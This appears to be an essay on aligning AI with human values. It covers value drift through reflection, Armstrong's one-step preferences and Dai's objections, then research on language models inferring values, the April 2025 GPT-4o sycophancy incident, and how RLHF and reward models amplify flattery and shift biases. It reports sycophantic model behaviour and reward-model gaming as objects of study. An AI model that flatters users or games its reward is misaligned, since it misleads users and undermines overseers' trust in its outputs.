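Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. On their account, if human values are only slightly off, an AI that followed them would fall short of the ideal but might still do tolerably well. If the values are wrong in ways that matter immensely, following them would be a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than people already cause by acting on those values.

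However, people who act on bad values can later change them. Suppose a prejudice does 1 unit of harm a year and people would abandon it after 200 years. An AI that preserved it for 10,000 years would do 50 times as much harm. This weakens Armstrong's claim that keeping biases does little harm. But such an AI would also make any omission permanent, so permanence is a reason to give the AI a goal that people can still correct, and not on its own a reason to drop a doubtful preference.

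### Losing values by thinking about them

Reflection can lead people to give up values other than their prejudices. Dale and Saad examine evolutionary debunking arguments, which claim that natural selection shaped a value for reasons unrelated to moral truth. They compare such a value to a belief produced by a pill. If you discovered that a pill had made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

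Philosophers have used arguments like this against selfishness, retribution and favouring one's own species. An AI might accept that people favour their own species out of tribal feeling, and then notice that loyalty to friends and family has similar origins. Dale and Saad suggest that it might discard that loyalty too, though people may be right to value it. If the AI extrapolated a mother's values this way, the result would include fewer prejudices but also no special concern for her children.

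Designers can't easily keep an AI away from these arguments. Dale and Saad expect a highly capable AI to find them or work them out, so one that didn't see them in training might change its values after people began to rely on it. Training an AI to accept every such argument would quickly give it values that nobody intended. Dale and Saad think designers would have to teach it to accept some and reject others, and that it could easily learn the wrong distinction.

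Someone who fully trusts reflection would say that the woman has lost nothing of value, since she would agree with each step. Whether that is right depends on how reflection changes her. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, and learning that the diamond is in box B helps him get what he already wanted. But Arbital's article also points out that if a pill made you approve of murder, murder would still be wrong. Long reflection could be like either, and we can't tell which from the person's approval at the end.

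Values can also drift without any single bad argument. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a forum post from May 2026, imagines making himself slightly more focused on consequences, then slightly harder to blackmail, and so on. Each change seems reasonable, but after a million of them he has become a psychopath and is pleased with the result. If each step preserved 99.9% of his concern for others, about 37% would remain after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Someone replied that a trusted superintelligence could foresee such dangers and help him avoid them. This helps if the AI already knows which changes count as losses, but the reflection was partly meant to find that out.

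### Armstrong's short questions

Armstrong prefers to stop at what he calls "the very first tentative step of CEV". In his *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the AI estimates how a person would react to a short question about something she may never have considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. It does not estimate what she would think if she were much wiser.

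He wants the questions to be short because questioning can create preferences as well as reveal them. Under the right conditions, people can come to endorse almost anything, and if some answers were easier for an AI to satisfy than others, it might steer people towards those. So he would count only her reaction to the first question in some period, perhaps a week. Nobody could ask her a million first questions, so the AI would have to predict her answers from what it knew about her.

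Armstrong also gives less weight to judgements about situations far from ordinary life, because the concepts people use may break down there. Someone who likes "natural" products may really care about health, tradition and avoiding pollution. These usually go together now, but they might not with very different technology. If plants turned out to be conscious, it is unclear whether they would still be what people mean by "plants". The conditions CEV imagines are even further from ordinary life. If a person wishes her values were more like her extrapolated volition, Armstrong would count that wish among her meta-preferences, but he wouldn't use the extrapolation's conclusions directly.

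First reactions also have faults. Armstrong expects people's answers to contradict each other depending on how and when the question is asked. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly believes he will still want apples. Asking him today what he will want tomorrow would produce the wrong answer. The post treats this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time instead of at a single moment.

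*A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) also raises the worry that further questions spoil the evidence. In its example, one or two questions would change a person's attitude to a violin. A reader asked whether the first answer might be the spoiled one, since thinking for longer can correct it. A second question might correct the first answer by reminding someone that she never has time to practise, or distort it by talking her into wanting an instrument she doesn't care about. Short questions would also do little to correct shared moral mistakes. If an AI asked an Ancient Greek whether it was good to die gloriously in battle, his first reaction would probably be yes.

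### Dai's objection

Wei Dai raised a more basic objection when Armstrong published an early outline of his theory. He thought the theory assumed that there is no moral truth beyond what people's preferences support. Suppose there is such a truth, and only pleasure and suffering matter. An AI that balanced a person's many preferences might then devote 5% of the universe's resources to what mattered and waste the rest. Dai didn't want to commit the future to the assumption that this moral view was false, though he didn't claim it was true.

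Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought this very unlikely. He was also willing to add some assumptions of this kind, because he was aiming for an adequate outcome and expected them to make only a small difference.

Dai also worried about using each person's meta-preferences to decide which of their preferences to keep. He would be less concerned if the AI did this for someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but he thought many people's meta-preferences were terrible. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the preferences themselves. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong love for someone or empathy for an enemy.

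Suppose a man loves his brother, an unbeliever, with a strength of 10, and has a mild religious belief, with a strength of 2, that he shouldn't. If the AI subtracts 2 from 10, the love keeps a weight of 8. But if he has a prejudice with a strength of 10 and a mild wish, with a strength of 2, to be rid of it, the prejudice also keeps a weight of 8. Armstrong's answer protects strong preferences from weak ideals, whether those ideals are foolish or good. It is a good answer only if losing the love would be worse than keeping the prejudice.

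Dai then asked how the AI would serve someone like MacAskill, who wants to discover his values by doing philosophy. The AI would seem to need to learn to do philosophy well. Armstrong said one could in principle simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied. Armstrong's own system would more likely produce a result whose reasons MacAskill could understand but which he would find rather ad hoc.

Dai feared that a scheme like this would lock in people's values before they knew how to settle philosophical questions. He had some hope that philosophers would eventually agree on their methods, as mathematicians and scientists mostly have. If they didn't, he thought countries would need to coordinate so that competition didn't force an early choice. Armstrong expects values to become fixed soon in any case, as people begin to modify themselves, and he would rather start from an adequate set than let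 them drift until they stop changing. Armstrong's argument is strong if people can't postpone the choice, but Dai's is better if they can, because waiting would do little harm compared with making a mistake permanent.

### Whether a bad person would reflect his way to good values

All this depends on how much people's values would improve with reflection. The forum essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, from spring 2026, defends an optimistic view using Putin as a hard case. It argues that rulers do many cruel things to stay in power, and would have little reason to crush their rivals if they no longer feared them. It adds that Putin has friends and presumably shares most people's sense of beauty, and that with unlimited resources and time to reflect, he would probably want a world full of happy people living recognisably human lives.

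The author thinks such a future would be much better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, but he would still prefer an AI that followed his own values. He also considers that a ruler might torture his enemies forever. Even thousands of victims would be few compared with the flourishing population of a whole universe, and he thinks very few people would want to create trillions of copies of an enemy to torture.

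Some commenters replied that people might still endorse cruelty after reflection. For example, a religious zealot who wanted sinners to burn in hell might stop believing in God and still feel that a just world would include their suffering. The author thought that someone who knew everything would need extraordinary commitment to keep such a view.

The essay assumes that a ruler's wish to dominate people would not grow with his resources, so he would be content with a limited number of victims. A better reply, which doesn't require the ruler to be unusually cruel, came from a commenter who pointed out that a selfish ruler's wish for other people to flourish might not grow either. He might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small court around him. The misery of 1,000 courtiers would hardly affect total wellbeing if a billion happy people lived outside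 the court, but it could outweigh everything good in that future if nobody did.

The author answered that most people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. That is plausible for most people, but less so for someone who saw his descendants as rivals. Another participant was more worried that Putin wouldn't reflect well. An AI that extrapolated his values would do the reflecting for him, but with an AI that simply obeyed him, he could give orders on the first day, before reflecting.

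### How much reflection to allow

Suppose an AI has found 1,000 possible preferences, of which 600 are real values and 400 are biases. Long reflection would remove 360 of the biases but also 30 of the values. Brief reflection, limited to corrections the person would readily accept, would remove 200 biases and 3 values. Suppose also that each remaining bias does 1 unit of harm.

| Harm from losing one real value | Net benefit of brief reflection | Net benefit of long reflection |
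|---|---|---|
| 5 | 185 | 210 |
| 30 | 110 | −540 |
| 100 | −100 | −2,640 |

Long reflection is better only when losing a value does little harm. If losing a value does 30 times as much harm as keeping a bias, brief reflection still helps, but long reflection replaces many small errors with a few large ones. At 100 times, even brief reflection does more harm than good. In the table, though, every bias does the same small amount of harm. If one of the 400 biases were a belief that some people may own others, removing it could justify losing several ordinary values.

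The AI could also take into account what people would conclude on reflection without deleting any of their preferences. Yudkowsky's rule about cheesecake suggests using conclusions that people are still far from reaching mainly as warnings. If an AI predicted that people would one day be horrified by a practice, it could refuse to spread the practice or make it permanent, while leaving them free to argue about it. If it predicted that a woman would eventually stop caring about her family, it would not need to act on that now.

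Corrections of fact are safer because the person being corrected can check them. Yudkowsky says people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, since people are bad at predicting others and too inclined to interfere with them for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions. But until people have good evidence that an AI can extrapolate their values better than they can themselves, the rule for friends is sensible for the AI too. If Fred wants box A and the diamond is in box B, the AI can tell him so. If he still wants box A, it can give him box A and keep box B for later.

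## Language models trained on people's choices

An AI can correct Fred only if it has worked out that he wants the diamond and not box A. Watching him choose boxes may not show which he wants. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models conclude from such ambiguous choices. Its example is a healthcare assistant that sees a patient repeatedly choose doctors who spend more time explaining treatments, even when she has to wait longer for an appointment. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. If the assistant then recommends only family doctors, including ones who explain nothing, it makes both errors, leaving out her wish to understand her treatment and treating a coincidence in her choices as one of her values.

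### Tying a value to a habit

The benchmark covers eleven values. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as non-maleficence (not harming others). The other five, such as tradition, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined these values with surface features, such as formal or informal language. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to draft a list of features, which crowdworkers then rated. The researchers kept 20 pairs of features that people considered shallow, equally attractive and relevant in many settings.

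Each trial begins with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who always picks the same combination of value and surface feature. The test question then swaps the surface features.

| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, formal language (always chosen) | Acts justly, informal language |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Acts justly, formal language |

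The model has to read short descriptions of two AI tools and predict which one the user would choose in the test question. If it picks the first, it has followed the value, and if it picks the second, it has followed the style. One option describes a legal tool that adapts to its users and tries to limit harm to the people involved, but may not fix its past mistakes. The other describes a tool that keeps to fixed methods and corrects its past mistakes.

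Ashkinaze and colleagues checked this material with people in three studies. Raters correctly distinguished values from surface features about 90% of the time for the features in the final list. In 200 trials, participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice 91% of the time. In another 210 trials, participants matched descriptions to the right combination of value and feature 98% of the time.

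The nine models, from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 answers, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the smaller model did better in only three of the five pairs compared, and the gap averaged 7 percentage points. Seeing 40 examples instead of a few made almost no difference. The models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42% of the time. They did worst with honesty and self-improvement.

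In the other 70% of answers, a model gave up the value and kept the habit in a single choice. The rule for doubtful items considers one candidate at a time, so it treats omission and wrongful inclusion as alternatives. Each of these answers contained both errors, so designers worried about only one of the errors would have objected to the same answers, whichever error it was.

### Whether the models were wrong

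Someone could reply that the models made no mistake, because the examples don't show which explanation is right. A user who has chosen formal language 40 times may simply like formal language. This is the cake eater's problem on a small scale, which is why extra examples didn't help.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and they think differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. When they removed the ambiguity by telling the models to follow the deeper value, the average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often focused on the surface features.

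The result with explicit instructions is the best answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that the models gave more weight to style. They did well on the validation tasks when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they may have misread the descriptions of legal tools and missed the values in them. People might find this hard too. None of the three human studies asked participants to infer the value from a list of choices, as the models had to.

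The researchers also asked only for a prediction. An assistant acting for the user could consider style the more likely explanation and still choose the option that avoids harm. Suppose it gives the wish to avoid harm only a 30% chance of being what the user cares about, but ignoring that wish would be 100 times as bad as ignoring a taste in style. The rule for doubtful items then clearly favours avoiding harm. Armstrong's advice is most useful in cases like this, because keeping the doubtful value sacrifices almost nothing. But the assistant has to consider both explanations and compare their stakes, because acting on its best guess alone would mean ignoring the wish to avoid harm entirely.

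The models learned about each user from the prompt, without being retrained. The benchmark therefore measures how already trained models tend to draw inferences from a short record of choices. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025. Models can also pick up a bias from the feedback that companies use to train them, as OpenAI found that same month.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in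 GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

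A small change in the weight given to user feedback can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 10 on the main signal and 4 with users, while the flattering one scores 8 and 7. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 8.8 to 7.8. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7. The two tie at 40%, and the flattering answer wins above that even though users like flattery no more than before. A thumbs-up is also only a means of finding out whether an answer helped someone, and Marklund and colleagues' theorem about means and ends shows how badly an AI can go wrong by pursuing such a means for its own sake.

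OpenAI's test results before the release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that test relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

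The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But the tests did not check for it, and avoiding it had too little influence on the reward.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to testers' judgement even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early and to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions. The change in weighting addresses the cause most directly, because people may enjoy flattery at first and later regret the decisions it encouraged.

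OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it called this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

### How training strengthens a mild preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight liking for agreement can grow. A reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons to score new answers, learns that agreement earns a little more. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by

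e^(β × reward)

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose people who compare two answers choose the one that agrees with a user's false belief 62% of the time. The usual formula for learning rewards from comparisons converts this to a reward difference of 0.5. If the original model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, the rate rises to 29% when β is 1, 65% when β is 4 and 97% when β is 10. A large β can therefore turn a modest human preference into something the model does nearly every time.

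Shapira and colleagues tested the starting point of this argument on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies, which optimises more strongly for the reward, produced more agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher and more correction on the others.

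They propose subtracting just enough reward from false agreement to stop it from growing. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5, and the rate would stay at 20% however strong the training was. They have proved that this is the smallest change that works, but they haven't trained a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained with it may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

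Reward models can prefer features that people don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They then compared the choices of four reward models, and of three language models acting as judges, with the majority vote of three people. Overall, the models disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs of answers. The exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (0.36).

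Some of this probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the experiment, models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. But people liked the structured versions too, and the reward models' choices on this feature differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs. A designer who removed the whole preference for lists as a bias would remove something readers want.

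The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about half the time, roughly as often as people did, but the language models acting as judges favoured them 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore make sycophancy worse.

Giving the judge a written rule may not prevent this. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model used that constitution to compare answers, but a reward model fitted to the comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scored answers on a list of named qualities, so the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. The trained models' assessments of a text then depended less on whether the user had said they liked it, even for kinds of text left out of training. A designer can make this correction only for qualities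 on the list.

### Corrections that remove something useful

A designer who finds a bias like this may try to train it away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined what happened after developers tried to remove length bias. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a short one of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. A good reward model should score the short and padded answers above the wrong one equally often.

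An older reward model showed the familiar bias towards padded answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove this bias, but these models penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues undid much of this damage by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguished long answers from short ones, then removing the part of each answer's representation that lay along it. This narrowed the gap between the padded and short answers, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. If a designer can remove a bias this precisely, keeping it isn't always the safer choice.

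The same method did not work for agreement with users. Fein and colleagues tested each of five reward models only on questions it answered correctly when no user had made a suggestion. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers couldn't reduce this without also making the models agree less with users who were right, or causing some other loss. The models' internal representations mixed mistaken agreement with the agreement that people want.

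Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which shares several authors with the previous study, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also stated its answers more confidently, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice scores didn't change. Training without the penalty caused no such fall in trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

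Users who had wanted shorter answers got them, but more of the answers were false. This is probably because a model that has to save words can drop phrases like "I'm not sure, but", and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment used only four training runs at each setting and a model with 3 billion parameters, and larger models might lose less accuracy.

The idea that a system may move from one irrelevant feature to another is older than language models of this kind, and Lamparth and colleagues trace related work on rewards back to 2017. They add a proof that no score computed from a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a real improvement in a corrected reward model from a bias that has moved elsewhere or a correction that went too far. This holds even if the designer knows the true value of every answer in the collection. The designer also has to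 look at the answers that a model produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind.

### What changes with a stronger optimiser

All these systems produced readable text, and their errors did limited damage. The length penalty lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on one test, while the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines loses nearly everything. These experiments can't show whether omitting a value from a far more powerful AI would be catastrophic, or whether biases that are tolerable in a chatbot would be tolerable in that AI. They do show that ordinary training produces both the error of including too many preferences and that of including too few, and that more optimisation strengthens a bias wherever the reward favours it.

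Training that optimizes more strongly for reward may even reverse the effect. Shapira and colleagues point out that, with strong enough optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose a model starts by agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time. Every correcting answer scores 1 and almost every agreeing answer scores 0, but one in a thousand agreeing answers scores 5, perhaps because it flatters the user unusually effectively.

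| Strength of optimisation (β) | How often the model agrees with a false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 98% |

A designer who read only as far as the second row would think that training was removing the model's sycophancy. She wouldn't discover the problem by checking average rewards either, because the average agreeing answer scores far below the average correction.

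She would catch this by following Lamparth and colleagues' advice, provided she examined the model at the strength she meant to use. That is easy with a chatbot answering trivia questions. OpenAI could also release a flawed GPT-4o to everyone, watch it for a weekend and put the old version back. But if an AI could act on the world faster than people could review its actions, running it to see what it does would itself be dangerous.
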